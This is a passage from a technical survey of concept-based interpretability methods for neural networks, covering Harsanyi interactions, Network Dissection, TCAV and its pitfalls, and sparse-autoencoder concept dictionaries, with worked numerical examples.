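where $\tau$ is the threshold for being salient, $\eta^{(k)}$ is the fraction left after cancellation and $\delta$ is a correction term. This is usually far below the number of possible sets of $k$ parts, but the limit becomes useless if the effects cancel almost completely.

Ren and colleagues checked the conditions mainly on language models, using ten words of each sentence as the parts. The average output rose as required in 85 to 90 percent of sentences, and $p$ was about 0.9 to 1.5. The models had on average 29 to 51 salient interactions out of 1,024 possible ones, while the calculated limits averaged 184 to 293. Sentences that broke the second condition also had few salient interactions, about 43 to 80 on average, so the proof doesn't explain every case of sparse interactions.

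Zhang and colleagues have since replaced the three conditions with two. The average output must rise as parts become visible, and the rise must be smooth. They tested VGG-16 and three ResNets on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, along with language models and a network for three-dimensional scans. Across all the models, the average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1. The 100 strongest interactions were enough to reproduce the outputs on all masked versions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.997. The researchers can measure the amount of cancellation but still can't derive it. In the convolutional networks, an average of about 25 percent of the absolute effect remained after cancellation.

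Neither proof depends on the network's architecture, which the group presents as a strength. But this also means that anything whose output rises steadily as more of the image becomes visible will have few interactions, whether or not it has learned anything people would call a concept. The proofs explain why there are few interactions but give no reason to count them as concepts.

### Masking values and image parts

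The results also depend on choices researchers make before applying the formula, such as the masking value. Suppose that hiding parts of the face with a skin colour instead of grey raises the output from 1 to 2 when the eyes are visible alone, with only the nose, or with only the mouth. The eyes now contribute 2 and the triple contributes 3, although the network is the same.

In the original 2021 paper, Ren and colleagues acknowledged that the number of salient interactions depends on the masking values, and they adjusted those values within a small range to make the interactions sparser. They defended this by noting that the effects still add up exactly, but that is true for any masking values. Li and Zhang's experiments provide a better defence, because they used plain average values for the faces and birds and still found few salient interactions.

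The interactions also depend on how the image is divided into parts. If the nose and mouth in the face example became one part, "lower face", the interaction of 4 would belong to a pair instead of a triple. If the whole face were one part, there would be a single effect of 5 and no interaction. Li and Zhang repeated their first test on faces that a program had divided into patches of similar colour. Salient interactions were again few, and some covered regions people could recognise, such as both eyes or half the face. This shows that sparsity doesn't require hand-marked parts, but it doesn't show that different divisions lead to the same concepts.

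For the ImageNet photographs, Zhang and colleagues divided an early feature map into 25 blocks and used the ten with the highest average activation as parts. The other 15 stayed visible throughout, which can change what the interactions seem to show. If the nose and mouth in the face example were always visible, the formula would assign the full effect of 5 to the eyes alone.

Masking a feature map also makes the location less precise. Each block in a ResNet corresponds to a square of about 40 by 40 pixels in the image. But each activation at that depth in ResNet-50 has a receptive field 35 pixels wide, so activations just outside a masked block still contain information about pixels inside its square.

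Smaller parts would locate a concept more precisely, but every added part doubles the number of combinations. Ten parts require 1,024 runs of the network, and 20 require about a million. The 196 patches of a vision transformer would require about $10^{59}$.

In 2024, Kang and colleagues developed a faster algorithm for finding interactions in functions that have few of them. In their tests on models for text and medical data, with about 20 inputs, matching a model's output nearly perfectly took up to a few thousand interactions. That is a tiny fraction of the roughly one million possible, but far more than the 20 to 80 that Li and Zhang found with fewer parts.

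Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) reported in *SPEX* that the faster algorithm fails in practice because the Möbius transform amplifies noise. Computing an interaction between ten parts involves adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, so if each output had an independent error of about 0.01, the interaction would have an error of about 0.32. Li and Zhang's results also suggest that large interactions are fragile. When they altered images of digits to mislead a network, their measure of how much the interactions changed was 0.81 for single parts and 14.89 for sets of six.

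*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) uses second derivatives of the class score to find pixels that jointly influence it, merges these into larger sets, and then estimates the Harsanyi interaction of each set from a random sample of its subsets. This avoids trying every combination of pixels and gives locations at the pixel level. But the method favours pixels within one region of an automatic segmentation, and by default it returns only five sets per image. It may therefore miss concepts whose parts lie far apart, such as eyes and a mouth.

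### Whose concepts these are

The same outputs can have more than one short description. Kang and colleagues replaced the Möbius transform with a Fourier transform, in which each term changes sign depending on whether the number of masked parts in a set is odd or even. They also reproduced a model's outputs closely with a small number of terms, but the terms were different. A short list of terms that fits the outputs well is therefore not enough to identify the concepts that a network itself uses.

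Zhang and colleagues accept part of this criticism, writing that AND and OR interactions are not the only possible description and that the explanation is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023), another paper from the group, acknowledges that no theory guarantees that the interactions match human concepts. It defends the interactions on the grounds that a few of them approximate the network's output and that they recur across samples and networks. Present evidence supports this defence best for small sets of parts in simple tasks.

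The interactions are also properties of the whole network. Two networks with the same outputs on every masked image have the same concepts by this definition, even if their activations differ. Freiesleben's first condition, that some part of the network be active when the concept is present, can't be applied here because the definition doesn't assign concepts to parts of the network.

Chen and colleagues closed this gap by designing a network, HarsanyiNet, in which each unit in the middle layers is active only if every image part in its receptive field is visible. The output is a weighted sum of these units, so each unit corresponds to an interaction with a known location. Ordinary image classifiers lack this structure. If the truck's tyre and wheel arch interact in one of them, researchers know that these parts matter together, but they need another method to find the units or directions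 responsible.

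## Testing for concepts that people have named in advance

To find the units or directions responsible for a concept such as "wheel", researchers can collect images in which people have labelled wheels, then look for activations that match the labels. The best-known methods of this kind date from 2017 to 2022, and later work has corrected or qualified all of them.

### Matching single units to marked regions

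Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of images called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and their parts. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. To test whether a unit $k$ detects a concept $c$, the researchers took four steps:

1. They ran every image through the network and recorded the unit's activation at each position of the feature map.
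2. They chose a threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5 percent of these activations exceeded.
3. They enlarged the feature map to the size of the image and kept the region $M_k(x)$ where the values reached the threshold.
4. They compared this region with $L_c(x)$, the region labelled as the concept.

The score is the intersection over union, summed over all the images $x$ with suitable labels:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

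Suppose a unit's regions cover 10,000 pixels, the labelled wheels cover 20,000, and the two share 1,200. The score is 1,200 / 28,800, or about 0.042. That is just above the cut-off of 0.04, so the unit counts as a wheel detector even though 88 percent of its region lies on other things. The fixed activation threshold also limits how high a score can go. If a concept covers 5 percent of all pixels, a unit that is active on 0.5 percent of them can't score much above 0.1. A low score is therefore weaker evidence against a unit when the concept is common.

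Bau and colleagues asked human raters to check the automatic labels for units in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which had been trained to classify scenes. They included only units that people had already been able to interpret. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 82 percent of the labels written by people but only 37 percent of the automatic ones, partly because Broden had too few words for simple colours and textures.

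The researchers also tested whether single units are easier to interpret than combinations of units. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found that random combinations were just as easy to interpret. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new axis mixed all the old ones. A later layer can undo this rotation exactly, so the rotated network can give the same outputs as the original. Yet the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 percent. A longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also concluded that units are much easier to interpret than arbitrary axes.

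ResNet had the most detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on objects. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input had no colour.

### Combining units

A unit can be a better axis than a random one and still be a poor detector. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, pointed out that a layer usually has far fewer channels than a network may need concepts, a situation now associated with the term superposition. At least some concepts would then have to involve several channels. To test this, they kept the thresholds of network dissection but learned a weight $w_k$ for each channel:

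$$M(x; w) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\right).$$

Here $A_k(x)$ is the channel's feature map, the bracketed term is 1 where the map exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The result is a predicted region for the concept. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the formula reduces to the single-unit test.

On images not used for fitting, the combinations usually did better than the best single channel. In AlexNet's first layer they matched or beat it for 91.6 percent of the 682 concepts with marked regions, and in the last convolutional layer for 75.7 percent. When the task was only to decide whether an image contained the concept, they matched or beat it for 85 to 90 percent of concepts in every layer. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few training examples or very small objects. In the last convolutional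 layer, accuracy in marking regions peaked with about 8 channels for object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours.

Individual channels also responded to several concepts; one responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. The single-unit method had partly hidden this kind of problem, because researchers usually displayed the images that activated a unit most. In many ordinary images of a dog or a train, the best single channel never reached its threshold, so it marked nothing.

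The learned weights for each concept also form a vector, so concepts can be compared. In the same layer, the vector for "wheel" differed between tasks. Its nearest neighbours were "bicycle" and "motorbike" when the task was to mark the region, and "headlight" and "car" when the task was to classify the whole image.

### What a successful probe shows

Fong and Vedaldi's combinations are probes, since they are trained to predict human labels from activations. As with any probe, accurate predictions show that the label can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network relies on it.

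In the toy layer with three units, the direction (0.6, −0.8, 0) separated the truck's wheel from the hedge. Suppose the network computes its "pickup truck" score from the same layer with weights (0.8, 0.6, 1). Moving the activations one step along the wheel direction changes the score by 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The probe can therefore identify every wheel correctly even though the score does not depend on this direction.

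Even the claim that the label can be decoded requires a test on new images, because perfect accuracy on the images used for fitting is very weak evidence. The last feature map of the 50-layer ResNet, flattened into a vector, has 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 entries. With that many entries and only a few hundred images, a linear classifier can almost always separate two sets of images, even sets chosen at random.

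### Concept activation vectors and TCAV

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tried to connect the probe to the network's output. A user supplies examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random images. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations that the two sets of images produce in one layer. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing towards the concept examples. Thirty pictures from an image search were enough in some cases, and the concept did not have to be among the network's classes.

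The next step is to measure how the score for class $k$ changes when the activations move slightly along the CAV. If $f(x)$ is the activation vector for image $x$ and $h_k$ is the part of the network that turns it into the class score, this sensitivity is

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C,$$

where $v_C$ is the CAV and the gradient $\nabla h_k$ lists how fast the score changes with each activation. Testing with CAVs (TCAV) counts how often the result is positive among the images $X_k$ of the class:

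$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

For example, if the CAV for "wheel" is (0.6, −0.8, 0) and three truck photographs have gradients (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, 3) and (1, 2, 0), the sensitivities are 0.4, 0.6 and −1.0. The TCAV score is 2/3 even though the average sensitivity is zero, because the score depends only on the signs. In a ResNet, the class score is a weighted sum of the channel averages of the last feature map, so the gradient at that layer is the same for every photograph. The TCAV score for any one CAV there must therefore be 0 or 1, however weak the effect.

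Any set of images produces a concept activation vector (CAV), so a CAV can be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. In the networks they tested, red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. The test also ruled out dots, which had falsely seemed important for zebras.

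The strongest evidence for TCAV comes from a controlled experiment. The researchers wrote captions such as "cab" onto photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions then showed roughly how much it had relied on the picture. All four relied more on the picture than on the caption for cabs, but for cucumbers this depended on how reliable the captions had been. TCAV scores closely matched both patterns. When 50 people were shown heat maps of important pixels instead, they correctly identified the more important of the two concepts only 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

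This supports TCAV when the concepts are as different as a caption and a picture. Real concepts often occur together, which makes them harder to tell apart.

### Errors in the direction itself

The random comparison images are one source of error. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, note that a user might get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images, so using four times as many images roughly halves the typical error. They confirm this pattern on images, text, tables and mixed data.

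TCAV scores may still be unstable. If a photograph's true sensitivity is zero, even a tiny error in the CAV determines the sign of the estimate. Using more images doesn't help, but averaging over $s$ independent runs reduces the variance of the score in proportion to $1/s$.

A stable CAV can still differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose one unit's activation is the sum of "wheel" and the photograph's brightness, and a second unit's activation is brightness alone. A classifier detects wheels best by subtracting the second unit from the first, so the CAV is (1, −1). But adding a wheel to a photograph changes only the first unit. Moving along the CAV also lowers the second, which corresponds to darkening the photograph. If darkness raises the "truck" score, the TCAV score will wrongly count that as an effect of wheels.

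Wenkmann and Garreau describe two corrections for this. The first takes the difference between the two sets' average activations, which gives (1, 0) in this example if both sets are equally bright on average. It is also about 46 times faster to compute. The second, by Pahde and colleagues, looks for the direction that best follows the concept's strength instead of the one that best separates the sets.

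### Layers, related concepts and position

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested three further properties of CAVs on photographs and on Elements, a set of artificial images of coloured and textured shapes. They controlled which colours, textures and shapes occurred together in Elements.

Their first test was whether CAVs for the same concept agree across layers. Let $f$ be the computation from one layer to a later one. CAVs $v_1$ and $v_2$ from the two layers are consistent if

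$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

for every activation vector $a$, so that a shift along the first has the same result as a shift along the second. The researchers proved that this requires $f$ to have a special form, which a real network is unlikely to have. In a ResNet-50, even a second vector optimised to match the first left an error.

TCAV scores from different layers of the same network can conflict. A probe for "striped" was more than 96 percent accurate in every layer tested, but the TCAV scores from only one late layer indicated that stripes made the network score "tiger" and "leopard" higher, while those from earlier layers suggested no effect. For 6 classes and 16 concepts in this network, the layers were evenly split on the direction of the effect in 2.1 percent of cases, and at most three-quarters of them agreed in 14 percent. Most results were more consistent, but a score from a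 single layer is weak evidence about the whole network.

The second property is entanglement, in which the CAV for one concept also represents another. In one version of Elements, only triangles were red. The class "striped triangles" depended only on stripes and shape, yet "red" got a high TCAV score. The score was not high in a version where all combinations of colour and shape were equally common.

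Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that the network used redness, since it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. That shows the network didn't need red. But red was a perfectly reliable sign of a triangle in these images, so the network could also have used it as extra evidence without making a mistake. Only changing the colour, or removing the direction for red from the activations, would show whether it did. The score alone can't show whether a network uses red or just has overlapping directions for "red" and "triangle".

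Entanglement also affected a network that detects melanoma. With random images for comparison, CAVs for medical concepts were only 50 to 65 percent accurate. Replacing the random images with ones that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept raised accuracy to 60 to 75 percent. But then the CAVs for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessel patterns, were often the most similar pairs, probably because they shared comparison images. The researchers concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores.

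The third property bears directly on where a concept lies. Because Kim and colleagues flatten the feature map into one vector, a CAV has separate entries for each position. Nicolson and colleagues measured how much each position $(i, j)$ contributes by computing

$$n_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_k v_{ijk}^2},$$

where $k$ runs over the channels. When the example images had stripes only on the left, the values were high on the left and close to zero on the right. The CAV then stood for "stripes on the left". With examples in varied places, the average over many CAVs was even.

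Wheels are usually near the bottom of a photograph, so a "wheel" CAV could easily represent "wheel near the bottom" instead. Adding flipped copies of the example images can reduce this bias. Averaging each channel over all positions before fitting, as Fong and Vedaldi did for whole-image labels, removes the bias but also discards all information about location. A CAV's dependence on position can also be useful. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAV for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while the one for stripes on the right often did no better than random CAVs, which showed that the network treated the two sides differently.

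### Concepts without a straight boundary

All these directions require a flat boundary between images with the concept and images without it. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives an example where no such boundary exists. Four classes lie at the corners of a square, with tigers opposite zebras and lions opposite cows. A straight line can separate any one class from the rest, so the network can classify all four, but no straight line separates the two striped animals from the two plain ones.

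Their method replaces the direction with a region. A function $\kappa(h, h')$ measures how close two activation vectors are, and the concept density at a point $h$ is

$$\rho^c(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_n^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_n^{-}),$$

where $h_n^{+}$ and $h_n^{-}$ are the activations of examples with and without the concept. The density is positive near the examples that have it, even if they form several separate clusters. In practice, a classifier with a curved boundary marks out the concept activation region. The new score, TCAR, is the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside.

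These classifiers were clearly more accurate on new images than linear ones. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared the TCAR and TCAV scores with the share of images in each class that had the concept. For photographs of birds, the correlation was 0.86 for TCAR and 0.52 for TCAV. For handwritten digits, the correlations were 1.00 and 0.60.

TCAR and TCAV scores measure different things, so the comparison favours TCAR less than it seems to. TCAR counts how often a concept occurs in a class according to the classifier, so any accurate classifier will agree with the human labels. Its formula doesn't include the network's output. If every truck photograph has a wheel, "wheel" can score 1 for trucks even if wheels have no effect on the truck score. TCAV at least tests for such an effect, and a network can be sensitive to a feature that is rare in the class. Concept activation regions improve on the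 linear probe, but they don't replace the sensitivity test that TCAV adds to it.

### The choice of labelled images

All of these methods need a labelled dataset, and the choice of dataset can change the result. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained one scene classifier twice, using two parts of Broden, ADE20k and Pascal. Of the 123 units they labelled by network dissection, 60 received very different names. One unit was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. These units usually scored below the cut-off of 0.04 for the other dataset's label, which suggests that most of them did not respond to both concepts.

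The CAVs also changed. For 32 concepts that probes could learn well from either dataset, the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This shows that a CAV is not the network's only direction for a concept. The network may still have learned these concepts, because quite different directions can separate the same images in a space with many dimensions. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the CAVs differ because the datasets' content does, with dogs, for instance, in 12 percent of Pascal images and 0.5 percent of ADE20k images. They advise using images similar to the network's training data.

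They also questioned whether the named concepts could explain the classes. If a network recognises bathrooms by their bathtubs, it should find bathtubs at least as easy to recognise. On a measure of accuracy adjusted for how common each label is, "bathroom" scored 43.3 percent, "toilet" 39.9 and "bathtub" 11.1. The median was 7.6 percent for Broden's concepts and 37.5 percent for the scene classes. Part of this gap may arise because the network learned the scene classes from a very large training set, while the concept scores came from linear probes trained on far fewer labels. Even so, a concept that a probe can barely detect is a poor candidate for explaining an accurate prediction.

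A list of concepts also limits what researchers can find. As Bau and colleagues acknowledge, a unit that detects something missing from Broden will score badly, even if its meaning is clear to a person. Newer measures have the same limit. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), which presents a tool tried on a network for medical tables, calculates a unit's selectivity for a concept by dividing its association with that concept by the sum of its associations with all the concepts on the list. If a unit has an association of 0.4 with "wheel" and 0.1 with "clock face", its selectivity for "wheel" is 0.8. Adding "dark ring", with an association of 0.5, lowers this to 0.4, although the unit hasn't changed.

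Longer lists of concepts would miss less, but people can't use very long explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to tick the concepts they saw in a photograph and then guess which of four classes the network had chosen. Some participants saw example images for each class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts present that people recognised | Correct guesses |
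|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | Not applicable | 60.0% |

With more concepts, participants took longer and did not guess better, and their guesses were barely better than with example images. When they chose among 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, 82 percent preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6 percent wanted 64. The researchers recommend a maximum of 32, based more on preference than on any sudden drop in performance. This limit is far below the 1,197 concepts in Broden.

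## Discovering concepts without naming them first

Discovery methods do not need a list of concepts, because researchers first search the activations for recurring patterns and then name them. In a large vision transformer, *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found one pattern that was active on the shadows of dogs and another that was active on barbers but not on their customers.

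### Why single units are not enough

The simplest approach is to treat each unit as one pattern. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why researchers abandoned it: many units respond to several things that seem unrelated, it would limit a layer to as many concepts as it has units, and the choice of axes is arbitrary. The last reason is the weakest, because Bau and colleagues found units much easier to interpret than randomly rotated axes.

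A common explanation for mixed units is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Suppose a layer has two units but three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for wheels, (−0.5, 0.87) for hedges and (−0.5, −0.87) for sky. The first unit is mixed because its activation changes with all three concepts. A patch that shows only a wheel has the activation vector (1, 0), which projects to 1 onto the wheel direction and −0.5 onto each of the others. A later layer can set the negative values to zero. A patch with a wheel and a hedge has the vector (0.5, 0.87), which projects to 0.5 onto each of those two directions, so both concepts can still be detected. If all three concepts appear together, their vectors sum to zero and none can be detected. Superposition therefore works only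 if few concepts are present at a time.

Real layers have many more dimensions. In 768 dimensions, two random directions are typically within about 2 degrees of a right angle, so thousands of directions can share the space with little interference.

The linear representation hypothesis is a general version of this idea. In the definition that Fel and colleagues use, an activation vector $a$ with $d$ entries satisfies the hypothesis if

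$$a = zD,$$

where $D$ is a dictionary of $c$ atoms, each a direction of length 1, and $z$ lists how strongly each atom is present. Three conditions must hold:

- There are many more atoms than dimensions ($c \gg d$).
- The atoms are nearly at right angles to each other, so that $|D_i \cdot D_j| \le \varepsilon$ for every pair and some small $\varepsilon$.
- At most $k$ entries of $z$ differ from zero, where $k$ is far smaller than $c$.

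### One problem, different constraints

If the hypothesis holds, discovering a layer's concepts means finding its dictionary. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main discovery methods all try to solve the same problem:

$$\min_{Z,\,D}\ \lVert A - ZD \rVert_F^2.$$

Each row of $A$ is the activation vector for one image or part of an image, and the matching row of $Z$ contains its codes, the strengths of the atoms. The expression is the total squared error of rebuilding the activations from the codes and the atoms. The methods place different constraints on $Z$ and $D$, and these constraints determine what a concept is.

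Suppose a layer with two units produces three activation vectors equally often: (2, 0) for a wheel, (0, 2) for a hedge and (2, 2) for a wheel in front of a hedge.

ACE, which Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, cuts images of one class into segments, runs the segments through the network and groups their activations by k-means clustering. The centre of each cluster is a concept. Each activation belongs to exactly one cluster, so each row of $Z$ has a single 1. With three clusters, "wheel in front of a hedge" becomes a separate concept, and nothing in the codes connects it with "wheel".

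Combined concepts like this can still be informative. In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) clustered activations in every convolutional layer of VGG16 for photographs of tow trucks, and measured how much the concepts in one layer contributed to those in later layers. One layer had separate clusters for wheels and asphalt. Both contributed to a cluster in the next layer that stood for a wheel on the road.

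Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the atoms to be at right angles to each other and chooses them to capture as much variation as possible. In the example, it returns (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which might be described as "wheel and hedge together" and "wheel rather than hedge". A concept is then a direction in which activations vary a lot. Fel and colleagues point out that PCA may therefore miss something present in every image, such as the dog's head in photographs of dogs.

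Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in the codes or the atoms, so contributions can only add up and a concept tends to be a part. In the example, NMF returns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and describes the mixed patch as a wheel plus a hedge. CRAFT uses NMF, and Fel and colleagues list another method, ICE, under both PCA and NMF. ICE factorises the feature map before pooling, so each concept keeps its positions, while CRAFT works on pooled activations, which no longer contain positions.

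A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes the codes with a small network, usually a single layer, and keeps most of them at zero. Some SAEs do this with a penalty on the size of the codes, while a TopK SAE keeps only the $K$ largest. A concept is then a direction that helps rebuild some activations and is absent from most others. In the example, "wheel" and "hedge" are enough if the SAE may use two atoms at once, but it needs a third atom for the mixed patch if it may use only one. The number of concepts in these patches therefore depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

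In 2023, Fel and colleagues compared PCA, k-means and NMF on ten ImageNet classes. These are their results for the last layer of a ResNet-50; lower is better for error and instability:

| Method | What a concept is | Reconstruction error | Codes equal to zero | Instability across subsets of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | A direction of high variation | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| K-means | The centre of a cluster | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
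| NMF | A part that adds to others | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) looked like the best compromise. Much recent work uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead, because researchers can train them in batches on hundreds of millions of activation vectors, and because they reconstruct activations more accurately than NMF at the same sparsity.

### A dictionary of 32,000 atoms

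*Into the Rabbit Hull*, by Fel and colleagues, uses a large SAE to build a dictionary of concepts for DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a huge collection of unlabeled photographs. The version they studied turns each photograph into 261 vectors of 768 numbers: 256 patch tokens, one class token, and four register tokens, which are extra vectors that belong to no patch.

The researchers ran 1.4 million ImageNet images through DINOv2 and trained an SAE on the last layer's vectors for 50 passes through the data. The dictionary had 32,000 atoms, about 42 for each dimension, and the SAE described each token with 8 of them. To make repeated runs agree, they required every atom to be a weighted average of typical activations, represented by the centres of 128,000 clusters.

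The dictionary accounted for more than 88 percent of the variance in the activations. This is a good fit for so few active atoms, but it doesn't show that the atoms are the network's own concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that an SAE can account for much of the variance and still miss the true directions.

The atoms themselves give more reason to think that the dictionary contains something real. Fel and colleagues looked at which atoms mattered most when simple linear classifiers used DINOv2's activations for other tasks. For dividing an image into objects, the top 50 atoms were all active along outlines and boundaries. The atoms used for estimating distance fell into three main groups, which the researchers found by altering photographs to remove some cues and keep others, for example by blurring them to suppress shadows. One group responded to converging lines, another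 to shadows and soft changes of light, and the third to abrupt changes in texture. People use the same kinds of cues to judge distance with one eye, although nobody had trained the network to estimate distance. Other atoms were harder to interpret, such as "Elsewhere" atoms, which are active away from the object they depend on, and atoms active only on register tokens.

### Evidence against a purely linear picture

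Fel and colleagues started from the linear representation hypothesis, but several of their results fit it badly. Three atoms were active across the entire dataset, which violates the sparsity condition. These atoms indicated whether a token was on the left, right or bottom of the image. The angles between atoms were also further from 90 degrees than the angles between random directions would be. Many atoms were clustered together, and some pairs pointed in nearly opposite directions, such as the atoms for white shirts and black shirts.

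Some of this structure may come from the method. The codes can't be negative, so an SAE needs two opposite atoms to describe a single scale from white to black. The rule that atoms must be averages of real activations also pushes them together. *Archetypal SAE* tested this rule on DINOv2. A measure of overlap between atoms was 0.73 for an ordinary TopK SAE and 0.97 for an SAE with a slightly relaxed version of the rule. The clustering is therefore weak evidence about the network itself.

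The tokens provide evidence that doesn't depend on a dictionary. Within one image, the patch tokens lay close to a low-dimensional surface and changed smoothly from patch to patch. The smoothness remained after the researchers removed the directions that encode position, so position alone doesn't explain it. But neighbouring patches often show the same object, so the linear hypothesis also predicts some smoothness.

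### Concepts as regions

Directions have another weakness as definitions of concepts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that people interpret an atom by looking at the images that activate it, so in practice the concept is a set of examples. In a simple SAE, this set contains all activation vectors on one side of a flat boundary. An atom that is active for tigers and cars could represent one concept that people have no word for, even though they will say it mixes two.

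Zhang, Lin and colleagues then ask when atoms can pick out a concept that people have defined. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A single atom can separate a concept from everything else only if the smallest convex region around the concept's examples doesn't touch the smallest convex region around all other cases. Several atoms can pick out more concepts, provided that a concept counts as present only when all of them are active. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's example, tigers and zebras lie at opposite corners of a square. Two atoms with parallel boundaries can pick out these striped animals, because the strip between the boundaries includes only them. But if examples of one concept completely surrounded those of another, no such combination could pick out the outer one.

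In their study of DINOv2, Fel and colleagues go further and propose that the network itself represents concepts as convex regions. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who described concepts as convex regions around typical examples. In their version, each region has a few extreme points called archetypes. A token's vector is a sum of mixtures, for example one that places it near "rabbit" among animals, one that places it near "brown" among colours and one that places it near "fluffy" among textures:

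$$x = \sum_{i \in S}\sum_j z_{ij}\,a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1.$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is archetype $j$ in group $i$, and $S$ is the small set of groups that matter for this token. The weights in each group add up to 1, so a token's weight on "rabbit" can't exceed 1, whereas under the linear hypothesis a concept's strength has no upper limit.

The structure of a transformer makes this plausible. Self-attention consists of several parallel parts called heads. Each head outputs a weighted average of a set of vectors, so its output lies in the convex region that those vectors span. The layer then adds the heads' outputs, so the total lies in the sum of their convex regions. Such a sum is called a Minkowski sum, which gives the proposal its name, the Minkowski representation hypothesis. However, the argument covers only the output of self-attention, and the small network that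 follows it in each layer may not preserve the regions.

Fel and colleagues describe their experimental evidence as preliminary. Straight lines between two tokens quickly left the part of the space where real activations lie, while paths from token to neighbouring token stayed close to it. Mixtures of only ten archetypes also reconstructed an image's tokens about as well as the SAE did. That comparison favours the archetypes, because the researchers chose a new set for each image, while the SAE used one dictionary for all images.

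### Why the same activations allow different dictionaries

The main objection to discovery methods is that they don't give a unique answer. In the example with wheels and hedges, PCA and NMF both reproduce all three kinds of activation exactly, but with different concepts. The mathematics permits this in general. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$ZD = (ZR^{-1})(RD),$$

so the atoms in $RD$ fit the activations just as well as those in $D$ unless a constraint rules them out. Researchers call this a problem of identifiability: the data don't determine which concepts produced them.

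Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, show that the problem remains even in a very small case. Suppose a layer has only two possible activations, $u$ and $v$, and each occurs for half of the images. There could be two equally common concepts, one of which always produces $u$ and the other $v$. Alternatively, concept $a$ could occur in three-quarters of the images and produce $u$ two-thirds of the time and $v$ otherwise, while concept $b$ occurs in the remaining quarter and always produces $v$. The probability of $u$ is still 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. But an image with activation $v$ certainly has the second concept under the first explanation, while under the other it is equally likely to have $a$ or $b$.

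More images wouldn't help, because both explanations predict exactly the same activations. Squires and Ravikumar prove that a unique answer is possible under certain assumptions about how often concepts occur and how they produce activations. Researchers don't know whether such assumptions hold for a real network.

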